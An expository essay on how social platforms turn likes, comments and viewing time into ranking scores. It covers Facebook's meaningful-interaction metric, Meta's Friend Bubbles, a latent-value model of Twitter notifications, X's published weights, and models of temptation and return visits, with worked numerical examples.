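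A correction to the metric's errors had to score well on the same metric to be approved. A change that removed quarrels from people's feeds would reduce the number of long comments, so it would look like a loss of meaningful interaction.

To restrict the change to certain topics, Facebook also had to recognise posts on those topics. An undated internal document, Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, says that the classifier for civic posts missed many of them in countries at risk of violence. It describes a month-long test of removing the downstream prediction for all posts in most of these countries, alongside two other ways of slowing reshares. These methods apply to every post regardless of content, so they don't depend on a classifier that understands the local language and politics.

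In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that the disadvantages of engagement measures outweighed the benefits for such sensitive topics. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) examined posts by 40 US news organisations and found that news in general then became less prominent.

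### Facebook's defence

Facebook has some good replies to critics of the change. It had already counted likes, comments and shares before 2018, so a company spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change". Another spokesperson, Andy Stone, argued that a ranking change could not be the source of the world's divisions, many of which had been growing for decades. Backstrom said people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and Facebook employs a team to find and limit the damage.

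The change also achieved some of what Facebook wanted. According to an internal memo, people considered posts shared by close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances, and these posts were more trustworthy. Tests in August 2018 showed that the change slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Time on the platform fell in those tests, as Zuckerberg had predicted, although a later internal note reported that people spent more time looking at their News Feeds in 2018. Facebook's willingness to risk a drop in time spent suggests that this was not its only concern.

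None of these results shows that people were better off. When Facebook repeatedly surveyed users in summer 2018, many said the quality of their feeds had declined. People often dislike changes to a familiar product, and these answers are stated preferences, but they are closer to a measure of welfare than the number of comments is.

In written answers to the US Senate, Facebook (2021) said that its evaluations did not depend on any single goal or metric, and that it would not consider a team successful if the team's changes increased problematic content as well as engagement. That is a sensible standard, but Zuckerberg's response to Stepanov suggests that a large enough fall in MSI could block a change that made the feed safer.

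### Support and hostility in the same count

The earlier rule for liking, v + αb + r > c, also applies to comments and explains why the count could not distinguish kind comments from hostile ones. If a kind commenter's concern for the author is α = 0.5 and the comment is worth b = 3 to the author, αb is 1.5. A hostile commenter wants the author to be worse off, so α is negative, and the comment hurts the author, so b is negative too. With α = −0.5 and b = −3, αb is again 1.5. Both people have equally strong reasons to write, and both comments earn 30 points if they are long enough, even though the author gains 3 from the kind comment and loses 3 from the hostile one.

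An altruistic like misleads a recommender about what the liker wants, but it at least helps someone else. A hostile comment can mislead a recommender about the welfare of everyone involved, because it hurts the post's author and the commenter may wish they had never seen the post. Giving more weight to interactions that take effort makes this problem worse, because people put effort into arguments as readily as into condolences.

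The well-being studies had also relied on counts, without measuring whether each comment was kind. This probably had little effect on their results, since close friends mostly write to each other in a friendly way. Facebook used the same approach on public pages, where strangers argue about politics. The closeness multiplier was meant to account for this difference, but a long comment from a stranger still earned 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, as much as nine likes from friends if those likes counted in full.

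Creators made the problem worse by adapting. Suppose a party's positive posts earn an average of 1 point per view and its negative posts earn 3. If half of its posts are negative, it averages 2 points. If it moves to 80% negative, as the Polish party said it did, the average rises to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.6. This 30% increase in MSI looks to Facebook like more meaningful interaction, even though neither viewers' tastes nor the formula has changed.

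Facebook's tests before launch could hardly have revealed this. The company tried three strengths of the new metric on some of its users, but a publisher has little reason to rewrite its posts for a small part of its audience. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, makes the general point that people learn from ranking which kinds of posts will spread, which changes what anyone can see. An experiment that shows two groups of viewers different rankings can miss this effect entirely, because both groups are choosing from the same supply of posts.

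Facebook could have tried to distinguish the two kinds of comment by their content. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) lists internal documents on surveying users about individual comments, demoting "troll-like" comments and removing bullying from the metric. This approach addresses the fault, but it needs classifiers that work in every language and can recognise a friendly insult. Creators could also still provoke long, polite arguments that users don't enjoy.

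### Friend bubbles on Reels

Cameron and colleagues describe a 2018 presentation in which an employee argued that ranking had weakened the meaning of friendship on Facebook. Because a good algorithm hides dull posts, accepting a friend request has almost no downside, and a "friend" may be only someone who might one day share something interesting. If so, friend lists are poor evidence of who cares about whom.

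Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, has since found a better way to estimate closeness. Meta's *Friend Bubbles* (2026) describes a feature of Reels, Facebook's short-video feed, that marks videos a viewer's friends have liked or reacted to. The viewer can tap a friend's bubble to start a private conversation with them.

Two models estimate which friends matter most to the viewer. Meta trains one on a regular survey in which randomly selected users say whether they feel close to a particular friend in real life. This model uses records such as mutual friends and past interactions to predict closeness for trillions of pairs of people every week. Meta trains the other on the likes, comments and reshares people make when they see bubbles. Meta shows a bubble only if the predicted closeness is high.

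The system then searches for videos that close friends have interacted with and adds a new term to the ranking formula:

P(video engagement | bubble impression)

This is the probability that a viewer will engage with a video after seeing a friend's bubble on it. Engagement includes watch time, comments and likes. Meta adjusts the weights to balance engagement against social interaction.

Asking people whom they feel close to is clearly better than using a fixed multiplier for strangers and group members. A private conversation between close friends is also much closer to what Burke and Kraut studied than a public comment thread is. But the new term rewards engagement with the video even if the two friends never talk about it.

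Meta reports that videos with bubbles get higher interest scores and more positive ratings in user surveys than videos without them, but it gives no figures. The comparison may also overstate the bubbles' effect, because a viewer would probably like a video that several close friends liked even without the bubble. Hiding the bubble from a random half of the people about to see the same video would show how much of the difference the bubble causes. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how the company also trains its Reels ranking on surveys of viewers' interest.

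Reactions such as love and laughter lead to more comments and private shares than likes do, and Meta takes this as a sign that a friend who reacts this way felt more strongly about the video. That is plausible among close friends. But in 2020 Facebook's researchers found that laughter was a bad sign on civic posts, so the same reaction may need to be interpreted differently on a politician's speech than on a comedy clip.

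Bubbles may also change why people press like. X removed one audience for likes when it made them private, whereas Reels now shows some likes to the people whose opinion the liker probably cares about most. Some users will press like on videos they want to be seen enjoying and not on the rest. Someone who presses like on a dull video to help a little-known creator now helps more than before, because the like can bring the video to their close friends. Those friends may watch it because Meta presents the bubble as a sign of what the liker enjoys.

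## Twitter's model of hidden value behind likes, replies and clicks

*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) proposed estimating the worth of each user action from data, whereas Facebook's employees had about a month to decide how many likes a comment was worth. The researchers tried the method on notifications that Twitter had sent to millions of users. Belli worked at Twitter, where Milli was an intern and Hardt a paid consultant.

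Social scientists often measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as quality of life or political ideology, by modelling how they affect things people can observe. Milli, Belli and Hardt did the same with latent value, the unobserved worth of an item to a user. Their variable V is 1 if the user values the item and 0 if not. In place of a weighted sum of actions, the recommender would maximise

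P(V = 1 | actions)

which is the probability that the user values the item given everything they did with it. A weighted sum adds the same amount for a reply whatever else the person did, but this probability can depend on the combination of actions. V is the measure of user welfare here, so a good deal depends on how the model gives V its meaning.

### The graph of dependencies

An algorithm had chosen to send these notifications, for example to tell a user that three people had just liked someone's tweet. The user could open the notification from their phone's home screen or click on it in a tab inside the app. They could then like the tweet, retweet it, quote it, reply, follow a link, watch a video or stay and read. In the tab, they could also click "See less often", with or without opening the notification first.

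Milli, Belli and Hardt represented these steps as a Bayesian network, a graph in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends directly on the first. V has an arrow to every action except viewing the tab, because people look at the tab for many unrelated reasons. Opening and clicking have arrows to likes, replies and the other actions that follow. Viewing the tab, opening and clicking also have arrows to "See less often".

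The missing arrows are also assumptions. The model has no arrow between liking a tweet and clicking "See less often", so it assumes that, among people who opened a notification and did not value it, those who liked the tweet were just as likely to click "See less often" as those who didn't. This assumption is crucial for altruistic likes.

### How the anchor fixes the scale

An anchor is an action with an assumed relationship to value. Milli, Belli and Hardt chose "See less often" as their anchor and assumed that users never click it on a notification they value, so P(V = 1 | "See less often") = 0.

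An example with invented numbers shows what the anchor does. Suppose Twitter sends 1,000 notifications and users value half of them. Users click "See less often" on 100. All of those must be among the 500 that users don't value, so users click it on 20% of unvalued notifications. Users also like 200 of the tweets, and 4 of these get a "See less often" click. If users click it on 20% of the unvalued tweets they like too, they must have liked 4 / 0.2 = 20 tweets that they don't value. They value the other 180 tweets they liked.

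People therefore liked 180 of 500 valued tweets (36%) and 20 of 500 unvalued ones (4%). Bayes' rule gives

P(V = 1 | like) = (0.36 × 0.5) / (0.36 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 0.5) = 0.90

The model estimated what a like was worth by comparing how rarely people reject what they have liked with how often they reject what they don't value, so nobody had to decide that worth in advance.

However, the share of notifications that users value is a guess. If they valued 60%, the 100 clicks would be 25% of the 400 unvalued notifications, and the estimate for a like would be 0.92. In this simple version, a different guess multiplies every action's probability of being unvalued by the same factor, so the actions stay in the same order. Milli, Belli and Hardt set the share at 50% and considered the choice fairly unimportant for ranking. Their probabilities are therefore more useful for comparing actions than for estimating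 how often people valued what they saw.

The general method needs three assumptions. First, whatever else a person has done, their chance of clicking the anchor must depend on whether they value the item. Second, clicking the anchor must not influence any other action, which is reasonable because people usually click it last. Third, an anchor click must provide the same evidence about value whether or not the person opened the notification first.

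The proof works much like the example. Let A be the anchor and b any pattern of other actions, such as opening and liking. The unknowns are how often b occurs with valued items and how often with unvalued ones. The log shows how often b occurs with and without an anchor click, which gives two equations:

P(b, A = 1) = P(A = 1 | b, V = 0) × P(b, V = 0) + P(A = 1 | b, V = 1) × P(b, V = 1)

P(b, A = 0) = P(A = 0 | b, V = 0) × P(b, V = 0) + P(A = 0 | b, V = 1) × P(b, V = 1)

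The first assumption is that the anchor rates for valued and unvalued items differ, which ensures that the two equations in two unknowns have a single solution. Under the second assumption, these rates depend only on value and on whether the person viewed, opened or clicked. The third makes it possible to calculate the rates from how often people view, open and click valued and unvalued notifications.

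To estimate those last frequencies, Milli, Belli and Hardt compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. Suppose people open 2% of random notifications and 6% of chosen ones (invented figures). The opening rate is then 2% for unvalued notifications and 10% for valued ones, since those average to 6%, and the probability that a user values a chosen notification they open is 10 / 12 = 0.83. If users valued a tenth of the random notifications, the rates would be 1% and 11%, and the probability would be 0.92. Milli, Belli and Hardt call this step heuristic and warn that people may click more on the chosen notifications simply because the algorithm was trained to get clicks.

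### The estimates for Twitter's notifications

The researchers fitted the model to three days of interactions with these notifications. They took action frequencies from the log, solved for the anchor's rates, and then estimated the remaining actions one at a time, following the arrows. The table gives the estimated probability of value after each action, for the full graph and for an earlier version without the arrows from opening and clicking to "See less often".

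| Action | Without those arrows | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Turns off phone notifications | −0.932 | −0.072 |
| Clicks in the tab | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Opens from the home screen | 0.442 | 0.685 |
| Spends many active minutes in the app | 0.157 | 0.719 |
| Watches the video | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Stays more than 6 seconds | 0.264 | 0.802 |
| Follows the link | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| Replies | 0.570 | 0.932 |
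| Stays more than 12 seconds | 0.245 | 0.948 |
| Likes | 0.672 | 0.949 |
| Retweets | 0.720 | 0.956 |
| Stays more than 20 seconds | 0.296 | 0.991 |
| Quotes | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A probability can't be negative, but the model's estimates can be when its independence assumptions are false. Milli, Belli and Hardt treated negative estimates as zero. They also tried a model in which all actions were independent given value. Its estimated probability for people who turned off notifications was −99.74, and most of its other estimates were negative too.

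The earlier graph failed because most actions came out as evidence that the user did *not* value the tweet. The researchers found that people were more likely to click "See less often" after opening a notification, probably because they needed to see the tweet before judging it. The graph had no arrow from opening a notification to clicking "See less often", so the extra clicks lowered the model's estimate of how much users valued the tweets they opened.

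In the full model, many active minutes in the app raise the probability of value to 0.906 if the person opened the notification from their home screen, but the figure is only 0.641 if they clicked it in the tab. This distinction is sensible because someone in the tab was already using the app, so the notification may have had little to do with the time they spent there.

Milli, Belli and Hardt argue that a measure meant to differ from engagement can't be tested against engagement. Instead they use a handbook on psychological and educational testing, which lists five kinds of evidence that a measure is valid. They checked one of them, internal structure, which is whether the estimates relate to each other as theory predicts. They expected every action except turning off notifications to raise the probability of value above 0.5, and likes to be a stronger sign of value than clicks. The full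 model meets both expectations.

This is fairly weak evidence, since they added the arrows after seeing estimates that contradicted those expectations. Opening and clicking pass the check almost automatically. These actions have arrows to the anchor, so their estimates come directly from comparing random and chosen notifications. Given the assumed shares of valued notifications, the estimates exceed 0.5 whenever people open or click chosen notifications more often than random ones. The estimate of 1 for quoting also looks too high, because people sometimes quote a tweet to mock it.

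The other kinds of evidence would take more work. Researchers could ask whether the available actions can capture value at all, whether the measure predicts what users say in surveys, and whether complaints rise once a platform starts ranking by it. A later audit of Twitter's feed did ask users about the tweets they saw. The last kind of evidence concerns why people act as they do. Milli, Belli and Hardt considered using likes as a positive anchor, but observed that people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation. People like tweets out of kindness, too.

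### When a third of likes are altruistic

Suppose that users in the earlier example also like 100 tweets by friends purely out of kindness, so that a third of all 300 likes are altruistic. They choose these from the 800 tweets they would not otherwise have liked, without regard to whether they value them. Users value 320 of those 800, so the kind likes go to 40 valued tweets and 60 unvalued ones. People now like 220 of the 500 valued tweets (44%) and 80 of the 500 unvalued ones (16%):

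P(V = 1 | like) = (0.44 × 0.5) / (0.44 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5) = 0.73

The estimates become more accurate if the model can also distinguish kind likes from ordinary ones. A tweet with an ordinary like then has a 0.90 chance of being valued, and a tweet with a kind like has a 0.40 chance. A tweet with no like also has a 0.40 chance, so a kind like is no evidence of value. A platform that was unaware of these differences and kept using 0.90 for every like would expect users to value 270 of the 300 liked tweets. That is 50 too many, and the whole overestimate comes from friends' tweets.

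The anchor can correct this even if the model doesn't include altruism. If people still click "See less often" on 20% of unvalued tweets, they will click it on 12 of the 60 they liked out of kindness. Adding the original 4 gives 16 clicks on liked tweets, which implies that 16 / 0.2 = 80 of those tweets were unvalued and gives the right answer, 0.73.

But someone who likes a friend's dull tweet out of kindness may also be reluctant to click "See less often" on it, even if the friend would never find out. Suppose nobody clicks it on the tweets they liked out of kindness. The total then falls from 100 clicks to 88, so the model estimates the click rate for unvalued tweets as 88 / 500 = 17.6%. Only 4 liked tweets have a click, which implies that 4 / 0.176 = 22.7 liked tweets are unvalued, and the estimated probability that a liked tweet is valued is 0.92.

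| | Liked tweets | "See less often" on liked tweets | "See less often" in total | Estimated value of a like | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No altruistic likes | 200 | 4 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Altruistic likes, clicks as before | 300 | 16 | 100 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Altruistic likes, no clicks on those tweets | 300 | 4 | 88 | 0.92 | 0.73 |

When users like some tweets out of kindness, a like is much weaker evidence that they value the tweet, yet the model's estimate of value for liked tweets is higher than when nobody does this. The model also underestimates tweets without a like, giving them a 0.32 chance of being valued when the true chance is 0.40.

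The assumption about the anchor still holds in the last row, since nobody clicks "See less often" on a tweet they value, but the model misinterprets the absence of a click. People are reluctant to click because of the same concern for the author (α in the earlier rule for liking) that led them to like the tweet. The graph has no arrow for this effect, which makes friends' tweets look better. Twitter's earlier graph had the same kind of mistake with the opposite effect, because people who opened a notification clicked "See less often" more readily, which made opened tweets look worse.

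Separating out the likes given out of kindness would not help, because no tweet in that group has a "See less often" click. The model would estimate that users valued all 100 tweets, when they valued 40. Strictly, the first assumption fails for this group because people never click the anchor, whether or not they value the tweet, so the two equations no longer have a single solution.

If kindness makes people click "See less often" on friends' tweets less frequently, but not never, the platform could add an arrow from "posted by a friend" to "See less often". It would then need to know what share of friends' tweets people value, and it can't use the log to tell friends whose tweets people enjoy from friends whose tweets people are too kind to reject. Comparing with random notifications might help, but only if users value none of them, which is hard to believe when the tweets come from friends.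 The platform would probably have to ask users.

### Choosing weights for noisy signals

Weighted sums are easier for staff to understand and adjust than a model of this kind. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, work out what the weights should be if signals differ in three ways: how closely they follow value, how noisy the predictions are, and how easily creators can manipulate them. In their model, two creators compete for one user's attention. The recommender's prediction of action j on item i is

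yⱼ(i) = v(i) + bⱼ(i) + ξⱼ(i) + eⱼ(i)

where v is what the item would be worth to the user on reflection, bⱼ is the user's bias towards taking that action on that item, ξⱼ is random prediction error, and eⱼ is the creator's manipulation. An altruistic like belongs in bⱼ. A friend's dull post has a low v but a high bias towards likes.

A signal's faithfulness, Fⱼ, is how much higher the prediction is, on average, for the better item than for the worse one. User welfare is the probability that the better item ranks first:

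Φ( Σⱼ wⱼFⱼ / √(2 Σⱼ wⱼ²σⱼ²) )

Here wⱼ is the weight, σⱼ² is the variance of the prediction error, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the signal-to-noise ratio into a probability. The best weights are proportional to Fⱼ / σⱼ².

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "more like this" button has a faithfulness of 0.6 but a variance of 0.09 because so few people press it, while likes have a faithfulness of 0.4 and a variance of 0.04. Dividing faithfulness by variance gives 6.7 for the button and 10 for likes, so likes should get 60% of the weight even though they follow value less closely. With these weights, the better item ranks first 97.7% of the time. Using both signals matters more here than getting the weights exactly right, since weights based on faithfulness alone still give 96.9%, while either signal on its own gives 92.1%.

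If the worse item is a friend's post and goodwill adds 0.3 to its predicted likes, the faithfulness of likes falls to 0.1, and their share of the weight should fall to 27%. If goodwill added more than 0.4, the platform should count likes as evidence against an item in this comparison. Likes would be as faithful as before if strangers had posted both items. No single weight on likes can suit both comparisons, so a platform that wants to correct for goodwill has to consider who posted the item.

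In the model, the best weights for the user don't depend on how easy each signal is to manipulate. Both creators are assumed to face the same manipulation costs, which rise with the square of their effort and are higher for some signals than for others. In equilibrium they make the same effort, so it cancels out and the ranking is the same as if neither had tried. Because this effort is wasted, the best weights for creators favour signals that are hard to manipulate.

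The result for users assumes that manipulation doesn't change an item's value. Milli, Pierson and Garg note that it would fail if the effort spent on manipulation improved the content. It would also fail if that effort made the content worse, as BuzzFeed and some political parties said happened on Facebook. Asking viewers to like a video to support a small channel is a form of manipulation that takes creators very little effort and relies on viewers' kindness.

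Milli, Pierson and Garg also tested their formula on a dataset of about 70 million links shared on Facebook, considering only benefit to users and not manipulation. They valued a "love" reaction at one and every other reaction at its correlation with "love". For each month of 2017, they ranked links with at least 100,000 views, using weights calculated from the previous month's data. The formula gave the most weight to "love" and "wow", whereas faithfulness alone would have favoured "love" and likes. Its rankings delivered more value than those based on faithfulness alone or on Facebook's own weights, which counted every emoji reaction as five likes.

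This result depends on treating "love" as a sign of value, but people can also press "love" out of kindness, though probably less often on a news link than on a friend's baby photograph. The formula's top links also included less misinformation and came from better-quality sites. This evidence is more persuasive because fact-checkers and other experts supplied the ratings. It is unclear how it fits with the finding by Facebook's own researchers that "wow" was especially common on misinformation.

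### What X has published about its ranking

The code Twitter released in 2023 used a weighted sum rather than the probability of latent value. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the author engages with. By these weights, a reply counts as much as 27 likes, half the figure in the interpretation CSMaP relayed. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted that Twitter edited the file soon after releasing it, which may explain the difference.

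According to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, by January 2026 X was predicting users' actions with a model based on Grok, the AI model from Elon Musk's company xAI. X released the working weights on 13 August. Hutchinson (2026), in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, quotes X as saying it wanted people to be able to judge "whether the system is fair, and why they see particular content". This explanation concerns openness and does not address how well the weights reflect what users value.

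*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the August weights also include 1 for a repost, 4 for following the author, −31.2 for blocking, −43.2 for "not interested" and −58.8 for muting. X explained that reports need a large weight because they are, on average, more than a thousand times rarer than likes. A weight therefore partly reflects how common an action is, so people can't treat it as X's estimate of how good or bad the action is for the viewer.

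"Not interested" is the closest thing on X to Twitter's old anchor, but the formula treats it as one more term in the sum. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the code released in early December 2026, the commentator Mick puts its weight at −55.72 and describes this as a heavier penalty. But the weight on likes has also risen, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the "not interested" weight has fallen from 86 times the size of the like weight in August to 79 times.

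Kindness to a friend can raise a post's score through both the "like" and "not interested" terms. Suppose a viewer would find a friend's post and a stranger's post equally dull. X predicts a 40% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of "not interested" for the friend's post, and 10% and 0.5% for the stranger's. With the December weights, and ignoring all other terms, the friend's post scores 0.28 − 0.06 = 0.22 and the stranger's scores 0.07 − 0.28 = −0.21. Slightly more than half of the gap comes from the viewer's reluctance to press "not interested" on a friend's post, and reducing the weight on friends' likes would not remove that part.

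X has also begun to address manipulation. Mick reports that X labels posts that push people to reply, share or click, and that, according to X's documentation, the ranking ignores predicted replies to posts labelled for pushing replies. One of the switches for this rule is missing from the public code, so it is unclear whether the rule is in force. Labels like these let X keep a high weight on replies while making them harder to exploit, which changing the weight alone could not do.

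In October 2026, Musk announced that X would move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reports that X is developing models that better predict how long people will view a post and whether they will finish reading it, though the effects on feeds are uncertain. Viewing time already had a small role. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives an August weight of 0.004 per predicted second of viewing, so a predicted minute added 0.24, about as much as a 48% chance of a like.

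The 2021 estimates offer some support for this change, since staying on a tweet for more than 20 seconds was a slightly better sign of value than liking it. The problem in the Bayes example should also affect viewing time less, because friends can't see how long someone looks at a tweet.

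## Models of tempted users, and return visits as evidence of value

Temptation is the main alternative to altruism as an explanation of the gap between engagement and welfare. Compared with likes, viewing time is less distorted by kindness and more distorted by impulse. Someone who stays up until 2 a.m. watching clips they don't much care for isn't helping anyone, and may well regret it the next day.

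Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have hoped the host would take the bowl away. The platform in their model aims only to make users happy, so any harm it does comes from misinterpreting users' behaviour rather than from pursuing profit.

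### Two selves in one session

In the model, a person looks at one item after another. With probability p, an item appeals to the person's impulsive self, which moves straight on to the next one. Otherwise, a deliberate self decides whether to stay. While the deliberate self is interested, it gets an average value of v from each item and gives up W, the value of whatever the person would otherwise be doing. After each item, it remains interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, it gets nothing from further items but still gives up W for each one. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content and q its span.

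The deliberate self's interest lasts for an average of 1/(1 − q) items, and the impulsive self then continues for an average of p/(1 − p) more. This gives the average session length and the average utility:

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Kleinberg and colleagues measure user welfare by utility, which here means the deliberate self's net gain. If utility would be negative, the deliberate self foresees this and doesn't open the app.

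Suppose that v = 3 and W = 1, and compare three invented feeds.

| | p | q | Items wanted | Items viewed | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobby lessons | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Sports highlights | 0.5 | 0.75 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Celebrity gossip | 0.75 | 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

People view an average of five items per session on all three feeds, but the lessons are worth ten times as much as the gossip. A platform that knew only the average session length could not tell the feeds apart. A complete record of session lengths would help it recognise the lessons, because short sessions would be more common there. The platform still could not distinguish the highlights from the gossip, because swapping p and q leaves the distribution of session lengths unchanged.

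### When more engagement means less welfare

Suppose a feed starts with p = 0 and q = 0.5, which gives sessions of two items and a utility of 4. If the platform finds content with a longer span and raises q to 0.8, sessions grow to five items and utility rises to 10. If it instead raises p by finding content that is more moreish, sessions also grow, but utility falls. At p = 0.8, people view six items and gain nothing. The company would see engagement improve steadily up to that point, but if p rose any further, users would stop using the platform altogether.

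Moreish content can be good for users, since a gripping video may also be a better one. If each item is worth 3 + 2p, utility rises from 4 to 5 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to zero by the time p reaches about 0.88. Sessions lengthen over that whole range, from two items to nine and a half.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the best for users, it must be more moreish than the best content, or have a longer span but less value per item, or both. The second case can occur without any temptation. A short course with v = 5 and q = 0.5 takes two videos and gives a utility of 8, while a padded one with v = 2 and q = 0.8 takes five videos and gives 5. They also show that maximising engagement works nearly as well as maximising utility if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. Engagement can therefore be a good target for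 some platforms, but a platform needs other evidence to know whether it is one of them.

Some of that evidence could come from asking people how much they had wanted to watch. In the table, the gossip viewers wanted two items and viewed five. A platform could also insert a reminder to take a break. People who are still interested will carry on, while those watching only on impulse will often leave. Autoplay should have the opposite effect, so if it increases viewing of gossip far more than of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

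### Enrichment and temptation

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, study what people choose to watch, not how long they stay. They give each item two values for each user: enrichment, which is what the user really wants to get from it, and temptation, which is its immediate appeal. The user gives these different weights when choosing an item and when rating it afterwards:

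choice score = λ_C × enrichment + (1 − λ_C) × temptation

rating score = λ_F × enrichment + (1 − λ_F) × temptation

The crucial assumption is that λ_F is larger than λ_C, because people reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it. With λ_C = 0.25 and λ_F = 0.75, three invented videos would score as follows.

| | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
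| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cat video | 2 | 9 | 7.25 | 3.75 |

If the platform knew the two weights, it could calculate an item's enrichment and temptation, because the item's choice and rating scores give two equations with two unknowns.

The best item to recommend depends on what the person would do instead, so it is not always the most enriching one. One of the researchers once ordered a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, and returned it unwatched four months later. They eventually saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do. Suppose the alternative is online gambling, with an enrichment of 0 and a choice score of 5. A person offered the documentary will gamble instead, so the platform should offer the science show, which the person will watch for an enrichment of 6. If the alternative is revising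 for an exam, with an enrichment of 10 and the same choice score, the platform should offer the documentary, because the student will turn it down and go back to work.

Adding a recommendation can also do harm in this model. A viewer offered only the science show gains 6, but will choose the cat video and gain 2 if the platform offers both. Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to recommend whichever item gives the highest expected enrichment in the current round, counting what the person gains if they reject it:

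P(accept) × item's enrichment + P(reject) × alternative's enrichment

The proof assumes that the platform knows everything except which alternative the person has at that moment. In practice, the platform would have to estimate most of this. The paper's estimator gives each user and item a short list of numbers for enrichment and another for temptation. It fits these numbers by penalising errors in predicted ratings and cases where the item a person chose has a lower estimated choice score than one they passed over. It also assumes that the choice scores of outside activities follow a normal distribution and that the platform knows how enriching these activities are on average, perhaps from a short survey.

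Anwar and colleagues tested the strategy on 1,000 simulated users and 250 items. It produced more enrichment than recommenders based on clicks, ratings, temptation alone or enrichment alone, even when it had to estimate the values. When the alternatives were tempting and unenriching, recommending by clicks did better than recommending by ratings because it kept users away from those worse alternatives.

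They also used MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings. It doesn't record which recommended films people saw and passed over, so they used the dates of the ratings to simulate those choices. They then assumed that ratings measure enrichment alone, fitted their model to the data and treated the fitted values as the truth when comparing recommenders. Their strategy performed best again, but the test can't show whether real people behave as the model assumes, because the model also generated the users' behaviour.

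### What the timing of a return can reveal

Return visits may be better evidence than session length because opening an app is often a more deliberate act than scrolling to the next video. Suppose three people could use the feed with v = 3 and q = 0.5, and their time is worth 1, 1.5 and 2.5 per item. At p = 0, all three visit and view two items each. At p = 0.75, only the first still visits, and views five items. Average session length rises from two items to five, but the number of visitors falls from three to one and total items viewed from six to five. A platform that compared visits as well as session lengths would notice the problem.

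Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to recover utility from the timing of visits. They use a Hawkes process, a model of events in which each event temporarily makes another more likely. The rate at which a person visits at any moment is

μ + Σ [ a₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + a₂β₂e^(−β₂s) ]

where μ is the person's basic rate, the sum runs over past sessions, and s is the time since each one. A session's moreishness, a₁, and its utility, a₂, both encourage the person to return. The rates at which these effects fade are β₁ and β₂. Agarwal and colleagues assume that β₁ is larger, so the effect of moreishness disappears sooner.

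For example, let β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1, and measure time in days. A moreish session has a₁ = 0.4 and a₂ = 0.1, and a useful one has a₁ = 0.1 and a₂ = 0.4. Each directly leads to an average of half an extra visit, so counting visits would not distinguish them. But the moreish session leads to only 0.04 extra visits after the first day, compared with 0.15 for the useful one.

The estimator represents each session by the average features of its items, and estimates the user's tastes and fading rates as the values that make the observed visit times most probable. Agarwal and colleagues prove that it finds the correct values with enough data if the two fading rates differ, the platform already has good descriptions of the items, and sessions vary enough to reveal each part of a user's taste. A session's contents must also not depend on when the user visited before, which is hard to ensure with a recommender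 that learns from every visit.

They tested the method on data generated by their own model. It separated impulse from utility well when the two faded at sufficiently different rates, but the errors in the estimated tastes were very large when the rates were the same. In those cases where the rates differed enough, ranking by estimated utility gave simulated users the highest utility available. Ranking by engagement gave them about half as much once their impulses conflicted even slightly with their utility.

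The test of different fading rates used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each for a single simulated user. A person who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that many sessions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a platform could combine the records of people who behave alike, which would provide more data but obscure the differences between them.

The larger problem is the assumption used to interpret a₂. The model separates an effect that fades quickly from one that fades slowly, but calling the slow one utility is a claim about psychology. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested their model in practice and that it leaves out long-term addiction. They cite other research in which utility and long-term retention go together, and expect their estimates to be at least better than engagement-based ones. That may be true on average and still be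 false for the people who most need protection.

### Habit also brings people back

A habit can last for years, so an estimator that treats lasting effects as utility could overestimate the value of a service people use out of strong habit. An absence can be misleading too. In an earlier model, *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022), good recommendations make people return sooner but heavy use depletes their interest, so they may stay away for a while after seeing too much of something they like.

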